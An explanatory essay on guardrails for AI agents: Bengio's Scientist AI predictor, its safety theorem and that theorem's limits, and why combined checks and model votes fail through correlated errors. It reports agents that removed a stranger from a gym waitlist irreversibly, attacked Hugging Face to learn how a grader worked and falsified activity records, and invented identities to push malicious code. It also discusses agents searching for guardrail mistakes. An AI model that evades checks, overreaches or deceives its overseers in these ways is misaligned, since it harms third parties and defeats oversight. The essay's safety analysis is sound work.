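A guardrail has to judge an action before another AI takes it, whereas an agent that runs an internal auction learns that an action is bad by taking it. The guardrail therefore depends on a predictor that can predict harm and that reports its actual predictions. The most developed design for such a predictor is Scientist AI, from a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

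Suppose an AI agent maintains the water company's pumps and wants to install a software patch on their controllers. The company mainly fears that a district will lose its water supply.

### Recording claims and observations

A language model trained to continue human text learns what people tend to write. If the company asks it whether the patch is safe, it may repeat what vendors usually say about their patches. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but software would first label each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven theorem. Everything else is a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time. The record "The vendor said on 3 March that the patch is safe" is then true even if the patch is dangerous.

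To explain this record, the predictor must also assign a probability to the claim itself. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by updating a set of initial beliefs (the prior) on all the data. Suppose the vendor would call the patch safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. A predictor that started at 50% should rise only to about 51% after the vendor calls the patch safe, since the vendor would probably have said the same thing either way. If the patch then passed a laboratory test that safe patches pass 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 91%.

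A component called the Explainer suggests statements that might help answer a question, such as "the patch restarts the controllers". Suppose the predictor gives this a 20% chance, and puts the risk of losing the supply at 4.6% with a restart and 0.1% without one. Its overall estimate is

0.2 × 4.6% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 1%

People can read and check these intermediate statements, but a network may contain knowledge that never appears in them. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves this problem.

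The method also works only if "the patch is safe" keeps its ordinary meaning in subjects where nearly all the data consists of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because one fact can explain what many different people say, and a distorted meaning would fit the data less well. They treat this as an assumption to test.

### How the guardrail blocks an action

The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the agent acts with the log-odds if it abstains. If the patch raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a threshold of 2 blocks the patch and a threshold of 3 allows it. The predictor can't supply the threshold, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

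When risks are small, a change in log-odds mainly measures the relative increase in risk. A threshold of 2 blocks an action that raises the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, but allows one that raises it from 10% to 45%. A company that cared about the total number of accidents would need a separate limit on the absolute risk.

The same rule applies to the predictor's own answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

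All this assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw that the patch would fix, doing nothing is also dangerous. Bengio and colleagues leave such cases to a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose the agent takes ten actions, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5 compared with abstaining at that point. A threshold of 2 per action allows them all, but if the increases add up, a risk that starts at 0.1% grows to about 13%. The design therefore also limits the increase over the whole deployment. Designers could divide this limit among the actions, but Bengio and colleagues have not shown that checking each action separately keeps the total within it.

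### Training without consequences

A predictor has an incentive to influence events if its reward depends on how its predictions turn out. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such a system might lie now to get more computing power later.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The predictor learns from a fixed set of past records, and the effects of its deployed predictions never influence its training or the choice between its versions. It can still learn to forecast those effects, including self-fulfilling ones. If the company installs the patch and the pumps fail, developers can add the failure to the dataset for a later predictor, but they must not use it to adjust the current predictor or to replace it with another version from the same training run.

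The formal definition relies on a symmetry between future outcomes that are equally likely under the prior, such as heads and tails in tomorrow's coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor the same as its counterpart with those outcomes swapped.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Forecasting "up" makes a rise more likely. If a fully symmetric predictor's forecasts push the number up when it is at 5, they must push it down when it is at −5. The predictor therefore can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point. It can still steer it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on which symmetries a situation has. The formal requirement applies to the training process rather than to every predictor it produces, since a half-trained predictor will make asymmetric errors by chance.

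### The safety argument

Even if nothing rewards harm, training could produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, on the premise that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental health chatbot gradually harms 100 healthy users. A predictor acting as the chatbot's guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each user, making 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 100 would make any particular error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

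The next premise is that dangerous predictors are rare before training. Suppose we sort randomly initialised networks into bands by their loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the posterior. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band.

Finally, training must not select for dangerous predictors. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band. No reward depends on causing harm, so C would be large only by some coincidence, such as dangerous predictors being unusually easy for the training procedure to reach.

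The theorem is that, at any step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R

A predictor is dangerous here if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this fraction by no more than 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 100% and therefore useless.

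The proof takes only a few lines because its premises already assume most of what it needs. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. R is especially hard to estimate because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so sampling random networks reveals little about the bands that matter. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only by extraordinary luck, and that not much evil can come from such a network. But most random networks are harmless because they are incompetent, and the second premise must also hold for the very few that predict well.

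Researchers could try to refute the argument by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would be evidence against the argument, though a failed search would not prove it. For readers who doubt that C is small, Bengio and colleagues also argue that with enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, and its guardrail would then be as safe as one that used the posterior. This second argument does not apply to predictors that are still some way from that limit.

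### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem defines danger by the posterior, not by what would really happen. If the patch had a fault that the data gave no sign of, an honest predictor would put the risk at 0.1% with or without the patch, the guardrail would approve the patch, and the pumps would fail. The predictor would still count as safe. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, people who misuse accurate predictions, or deliberately misleading questions. Designers must also choose the right harm to check for, because a guardrail that checks only for lost supply could approve a patch that contaminates the water.

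The theorem covers the release of the predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built around the predictor to later work, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent maintaining the pumps is safe.

An earlier method, from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), allows for some uncertainty about hazards. It considers a set of possible theories of the world, one of which is correct, without knowing which one. Averaging the theories' estimates of harm could be a mistake if the correct theory disagrees with most of the others, while always using the highest estimate would give implausible theories too much influence. The method therefore multiplies each theory's probability by its estimate of harm and follows the theory with the highest product.

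Suppose three theories about the patch have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the risk of harm under them is 0.1%, 2% and 60% respectively. The weighted average risk is about 0.9%, but the guardrail uses the risk from the theory with the highest product of probability and risk. That is the third theory, so the guardrail treats the risk as 60%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations, this cautious estimate will be at least as high as the true risk. The proof requires that the true theory is among those considered and starts with a probability above zero.

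*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that checking this condition for a system used in open-ended situations requires already knowing that its model of the world is adequate, and the guarantee was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. If no available theory is true, the one that best fits the data may still be wrong about harm. The 2026 paper also assumes that a correct theory is available, because language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model. This reason makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't ensure that the data will identify the correct theory before the agent proposes something dangerous.

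### Does choosing between models bring consequences back?

Suppose developers train ten predictors, try them all with customers and keep the one that customers like best. This choice rewards flattery, even though no training run did. Developers would also be selecting for the effects of forecasts if they kept the predictor that proved most accurate after deployment, since a predictor can improve its record by influencing events.

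Bengio and colleagues reply that their rule already forbids such choices, because developers may compare versions only on measures calculated from the fixed dataset. Developers can't even select the version they expect to cause the least harm when deployed. Safety decisions belong in the guardrail, where people can inspect the criteria.

Breaking the rule once, by choosing among ten predictors, can increase the risk at most tenfold, because the chance that the chosen predictor is dangerous can't exceed the chance that at least one of the candidates is. Repeated selection is more worrying. If developers choose one of ten in each of ten rounds, and start each round from the previous winner, the risk could in principle increase by a factor of ten billion.

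A laboratory can follow the rule within one training run, but enforcing it across an industry is harder. Customers will still drop predictors they dislike, and companies will build on designs that sold well. The theorem covers a predictor from a single run and doesn't limit which predictors this market selection might favour.

### Can one error be enough?

An agent with access to important systems may need only one approval to do serious harm, whereas a chatbot may need thousands. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a minor real case. An Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. With higher stakes, a single mistaken approval could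 let an agent cut off a district's water, or switch off the guardrail so that it needed no further approvals.

If one predictor in 100 would make an error that is enough to cause disaster, then one predictor in 100 is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. For other dangerous decisions, they recommend strict thresholds and abstaining when the predictor is uncertain. They also argue that, with enough training, the predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior is not. But that claim covers the questions people usually ask, and the predictor may still make confident errors on unusual ones.

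Many errors can also have a single cause. A guardrail that wrongly treats flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 of the chatbot's harmful replies. If one predictor in 100 had this misconception, the figure of one in 10^20,000 would be irrelevant. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would count as dangerous, and that training would usually penalise its misconception for conflicting with other evidence. This is reasonable when the data contradict the misconception, but when the data support it, the posterior contains the same mistake, which falls outside the theorem's definition of danger.

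### Will an agent find the predictor's mistakes?

Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful proposal in 1,000. An agent that makes one harmful proposal will almost certainly fail to get it approved. If it can try 1,000 different versions, and the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The premise that coordinated errors are rare therefore gives little protection against a capable agent, because the agent can search for the errors it needs and they don't have to be coordinated.

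If developers reward an agent for completing tasks, training will reinforce any wording that gets a useful but dangerous action approved, even if the agent doesn't intend harm.

There is evidence that agents will study the systems that check them. Lu and Bengio describe how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, mainly to learn how an automated grader worked and to make their answers look legitimate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also developed ways to make the activity record show a different command from the one they had run. These agents faced a grader rather than a guardrail, and the check they were trying to evade didn't exist. But agents that shared information this way could quickly learn what a guardrail approves, and a predictor can't judge an action properly from a false description of it.

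Bengio accepts that search is a serious problem. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he compared it to jailbreaking, in which users find prompts that get around a model's safety training, and called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail will ever be perfect. One of his replies is that the predictor should estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject proposals the predictor can't judge well. This would make the search harder, but the reliability estimate can also be wrong, and a determined agent would look for proposals that the predictor confidently misjudges.

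Bengio's other reply is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network. Developers could then stop the agent from pursuing plans in areas where the guardrail is unreliable. This may help with new agents, but he first intends to use the guardrail on agents that other companies have already built. He calls this a partial measure to gain time.

The water company could also limit the search by suspending the agent after three refusals. This would reduce the chance of a mistaken approval from 63% to about 0.3%, but false alarms would sometimes cause the company to suspend a harmless agent. The limit would fail if the agent had a copy of the predictor, or enough records of past decisions to imitate it, because the agent could then test actions privately.

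Bengio hopes eventually to build an agent from the predictor itself, by using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Taking the highest-rated action would turn the predictor into a decision mechanism that uses the max rule, which tends to favour actions that the predictor overrates. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for this agent, but the 2026 theorem does not cover it.

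### Experiments so far

No experiment has yet tested the central claim that consequence-invariant training almost never produces dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues leave that test to future work. The closest experiment, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, tested guardrails based on a cautious estimate of harm in a toy bandit problem. The guardrails worked at strict thresholds but often failed at looser ones. The experiment did not test whether training produces honest predictors.

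In the interview, Bengio described plans to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion weights) from scratch, and to continue training an existing model on the new objective. The second approach is much cheaper but loses the guarantee, because the argument for it applies only when training starts from a random network. An existing model has already learned to imitate and please people. Bengio thinks a guardrail made this way could still be better than the monitors companies use now, and hopes to show that models become less deceptive without becoming less capable.

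Even if these experiments succeed, they may not show how the guardrail performs against an agent that searches for mistakes. To test this, researchers could reward an agent for completing tasks while the guardrail screens its proposals, and count how many harmful proposals the guardrail approves as the agent makes more attempts.

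## Are combined mechanisms safer than single ones?

A guardrail sometimes approves a harmful action, so a developer might add a second guardrail or a human reviewer. *Issues with Futarchy* argues that a policy that has passed several very different tests is unlikely to be actively harmful, whereas a single test can miss a danger that another would have caught. But two checks may fail on the same actions, and a check that comes after a market can change what the market's prices mean.

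### The main combinations

| Combination | Weakness it addresses | Best support so far |
|---|---|---|
| A policy market chooses and decision markets reduce the noise | Volatile charges in policy markets, void bets in decision markets | Partial proof |
| Markets advise and people decide | A bad measure of success, or a bought price | Argument and a few pilots |
| A reviewer or guardrail can stop the market's choice | Harmful proposals that win on price | Argument |
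| Several models vote, or the principal averages their forecasts | One model's mistakes | Experiments, often with small gains |
| Several models must find the same answer likely | One malicious model | Proof |

The commenter who proposed policy markets suggests combining them with decision markets. Policy markets would choose the actions by drawing a policy at random, with each policy's chance proportional to the money behind it. Decision markets would be used only to make the charges less volatile.

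One way to do this is to charge every policy its forecast loss in every round, then correct the charge for the policy drawn. Let f be the forecast loss, L the actual loss and p the chance of drawing the policy. The policy pays f when the system doesn't draw it, and

f + (L − f)/p

when it does. If the decision market fixes f before the draw, the average charge is L, however wrong the forecast. Suppose the system draws a policy once in 40 rounds and the policy loses 0.5. Without a forecast, it pays 20 when drawn and nothing otherwise, a standard deviation of about 3.1. With a forecast of 0.45, it pays 2.45 when drawn and 0.45 otherwise, and the standard deviation falls to 0.3. A rich trader can still push the forecast, which may add noise but can't change the average. The commenter suspected that some combination of this kind is optimal, but did not prove it.

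Leaving the decision to people guards against a bad measure of success. Velora Growth Committee and Futarchy.fi's *PIP-72* proposed a pilot that would use $50,000 from the treasury of Velora, a crypto organisation, to fund trading. Over seven days, traders would price Velora's token with and without a proposal. The market would recommend approval if the average price was at least 1% higher with the proposal, but voters could ignore the recommendation. If they voted on information the traders lacked, decision selection bias would return.

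*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* proposes combining quadratic voting with decision markets. In quadratic voting, casting v votes costs v², so people buy more votes on the questions they care about most. The decision markets estimate each project's wider effect on welfare, and the mechanism adds the votes that imaginary members would have cast if they valued the projects by those amounts. A false market price would therefore shift the vote but not necessarily decide it.

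A principal can also split its budget between mechanisms, as Optimism did when it had a market and a council each allocate 500,000 tokens. *InfoFi Domain*, whose authors ran the market, attributes $61.50 of deposit growth per token to the market's picks and $0.28 to the council's, a ratio of about 219. The ratio is large mainly because the council's figure was close to zero. Still, splitting the budget limited how much either mechanism could waste and let Optimism compare the two.

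Lu and Bengio describe a many-layered system for AI agents in which a predictor such as Scientist AI, ordinary software controls and independent verifiers all examine a proposed action. Software around the agent can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or fall back on a safer option. A separate monitor receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent has little chance to detect or influence the monitor. They base their case for this design on recent incidents and report no tests of it.

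### When does a second check help?

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.25%. Now suppose a common cause, such as a type of attack that neither check can recognise, makes both fail 1% of the time, while each still misses 5% in total. Outside those cases, each misses about 4.04%, so the chance that both miss a harmful action is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² = 0.0116

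or about 1.2%, more than four times the independent figure. A third check with the same weakness would lower this only to about 1.0%, because the common cause alone accounts for 1%.

The difference grows if an agent can try again. With 100 different attempts, it would have a 22% chance of getting a harmful action past two independent checks, but a 69% chance if the checks share this weakness.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to methods for making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, and in one case in ten if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then judged which of seven general conditions could make each of seven methods fail. Three methods that train ordinary language models on feedback from people or other models shared almost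 all their weaknesses.

Scientist AI had among the fewest weaknesses, but companies might reject it because it reduces performance. Dung and Mai were unsure whether it could collude with an agent it was supervising. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which directly alters a network's internal activity, were a promising pair. Only one of the seven conditions, a model generalising dangerously from its safety training, clearly defeated both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers which methods could fail together but not how often they would.

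### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

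*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A guardrail might therefore be too lenient with an agent built from a similar model.

A vote among language models can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting doesn't identify which model is right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

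Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of c, the judges are worth

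n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, although independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong one. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on this dataset and lost to its best member on two others. If two safety checks had the same correlation and each missed 5% of harmful actions, both would miss about 2.1%.

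Models bought from different companies can still make correlated errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by measuring how much one model's answers help a compression program shorten another's. They then looked at the models' mistakes on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no relation to shared failure. A principal could use the compression measure to choose predictors, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

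Averaging forecasts helps only if the forecasts differ. The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If two forecasters give 60% and 80% to an event that happens, their squared errors average 0.10, and the squared error of the 70% average is 0.09.

In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast the results of 104 football matches. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943. The models' errors ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and averaging their forecasts improved on the typical model's error by only 0.0047. Good forecasters should often agree, so agreement alone doesn't prove that they share a fault. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between models' forecasting errors, but this is partly a product of the method, which compares every forecast with the same outcome. For example, two forecasters who always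 answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure.

Carefully choosing which models' forecasts to combine may help more than simple averaging. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four of the models. Although Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, leaving it out lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores zero. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Grok 4's forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so the best one probably looks better than it is.

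According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), giving each model its own share of the evidence avoids herding. The survey also reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of the same model.

All these experiments used exam questions, judgements about text or forecasts of public events, so they don't show how often two guardrails would approve the same harmful action. But they give a developer good reason not to assume that guardrails fail independently.

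### When a reviewer makes the market choose badly

Suppose the water company can renew its existing pump software, which is worth 0.7 for certain, or buy a new version, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. If the market chooses the new version, a reviewer tests it and, if it is bad, has an 80% chance of stopping it. If the reviewer stops it, the operator cancels contracts on the new version, and the company ends up with nothing because the old licence has already expired.

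In 100 such cases, the new version is good in 50 and bad in 50, and the reviewer stops 40 of the bad ones. The contracts stand in the other 60 cases and pay a dollar in 50 of them, so they trade near 83 cents. The market therefore selects the new version, although choosing it yields only 0.5 on average. Without the reviewer, the contracts would be worth 50 cents, and the company would correctly keep the old software. Adding a competent reviewer therefore lowers the company's average result by 0.2.

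A better reviewer makes the price more misleading. If the reviewer stops a share c of bad versions, the contract is worth

1/(2 − c)

which exceeds 0.7 once c is above about 57%, and reaches a full dollar if the reviewer catches every bad version. The traders are pricing the contract correctly. The bias comes from information that arrives after they set the price and before the final decision, which is the sequence Hanson warns against.

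The reviewer also reduces the reward for finding faults. A trader who discovers that the new version is bad can sell contracts at 83 cents, but four times out of five the operator will cancel the trade. The expected profit is about 17 cents per contract, compared with 50 cents without the reviewer.

The same error could arise in an AI agent that doesn't use a market. If developers drop blocked attempts from the training data, the agent learns only from the results of approved actions. It will then overrate the kinds of action its guardrail often blocks.

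Someone proposing a project can create the bias on purpose. In an example from *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a marketing campaign costs $600,000 and is worth $1.2 million if it includes a deal with a major exchange, but only $100,000 if it doesn't. The deal has a 20% chance of going through, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But if news of the deal arrives during trading, the proposal will pass mainly if the deal has been made. Contracts conditional on approval can therefore trade high enough to pass a proposal that loses money on average.

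### Pricing the whole procedure

The water company can fix its market by changing what the contracts describe. A contract on "choose the new version and send it to review" would pay according to the final result, and would pay nothing if the reviewer stopped the new version. This contract would be worth 50 cents, and the company would keep its old software.

If the old licence hasn't expired, the company can return to the old software after a failed review. Of 100 cases, 50 then yield 1, 40 yield 0.7 and 10 yield 0, an average of 0.78. Trying the new version is now the right choice, and the price of the contract on the whole procedure shows this. The contract with refunds would trade at 83 cents in both situations, so its price couldn't be used to tell a good plan from a bad one.

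The reviewer could also report before trading starts. The new version would pass 60% of the time, and its price of 83 cents would then be an accurate forecast. When it failed, the company would renew the old software, so the average result would again be 0.78. This works well for two options but could take a lot of work for a hundred, because the reviewer would have to test many that the market would never choose. Hanson's remedy, a separate decision market at each step, leads to a similar design in which "send it to review" is its own option.

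Contracts on the whole procedure give the reviewer a new way to profit from stopping a good version. A reviewer who has sold these contracts at 50 cents can earn 50 cents on each by stopping it, but would earn nothing under the refund rule. Overcoming Bias recommends letting people with inside information trade, but a reviewer who can veto the choice afterwards should publish any findings and stay out of the market.

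The company could also let a few randomly chosen versions skip the review and settle only the contracts on those. The price would then show what the new version is worth without a reviewer. However, the company would sometimes have to run software that the reviewer would have stopped, and the price would leave out the benefit of being able to return to the old version.

### Requiring several models to agree

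Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove a guarantee that does not assume independent errors. Their method combines k models and compares the result with the s safest of them, without knowing which those are. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and generates an answer from it. It then calculates how likely each model was to give that answer, and accepts it with a probability equal to

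(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

With three models and s set to 2, the algorithm always accepts an answer that all three would give with the same probability. If one model would give an answer 10% of the time and the other two would each give it 0.01% of the time, the algorithm accepts it in about 0.3% of the rounds in which it comes up. A malicious model therefore has trouble getting an unusual answer accepted.

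Kalai and colleagues prove that the combined mechanism's chance of giving a harmful answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. Suppose there are three models, s is 2 and R is 10. If the two safest models average a one in a million chance of harm, the combined chance is at most one in 100,000, however unsafe the third model is.

The algorithm may often give no answer. Let Z be the overlap between the models, found by adding up the average of the s lowest probabilities over every possible answer. The chance of abstaining is

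(1 − Z)^R

With ten rounds, this is about 11% if the overlap is 0.2 and about 90% if it is 0.01. Even safe language models may overlap very little when they write long answers. The method should work better when models choose from a short list of actions, because they are more likely to choose the same one.

The guarantee depends on how safe the s safest models are, so if one jailbreak works on all three models, the combination is unsafe too. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be more useful against a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in two of the three models. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time and doesn't cover whether an accepted answer is useful or an accepted forecast is honest.

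### Blocked actions and unclear responsibility

Extra checks also stop good actions. Suppose two independent checks each miss 5% of harmful actions and wrongly block 5% of good ones. If either check can block an action, only 0.25% of harmful actions get through, but 9.75% of good ones are blocked. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the second check blocks about 1,000 more good actions for every additional harmful one it stops. This may be worthwhile to prevent a catastrophe, but probably not to prevent a leaking main.

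If both checks must object before an action is blocked, the figures are reversed, and 9.75% of harmful actions get through. A majority vote of three checks reduces both kinds of error to about 0.7%, but only if their mistakes are independent.

Combining mechanisms can also make people less careful. *Issues with Futarchy* warns that if markets set policy, nobody may feel responsible for vetoing an atrocity. A reviewer who checks actions that a guardrail has approved may likewise assume it has already caught anything serious, so the two can fail together even if they share no technical fault. If each would miss 5% of harmful actions alone, but the reviewer misses 20% of those the guardrail has approved, together they miss 1% instead of the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent.

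Lu and Bengio's account of recent incidents shows that warnings can go unused. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication between agents in late May 2026 but did not recognise the wider danger, and the tests continued until security monitoring triggered a broader investigation on 19 July. Counting approvals also gives little protection if an agent can create the approvers. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to make the change appear independently supported.

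Lu and Bengio propose keeping records of warnings, decisions and interventions so that investigators can find out which check failed. In the OpenAI case, someone would also have needed to be responsible for connecting the early warnings and to have the authority to stop the tests.
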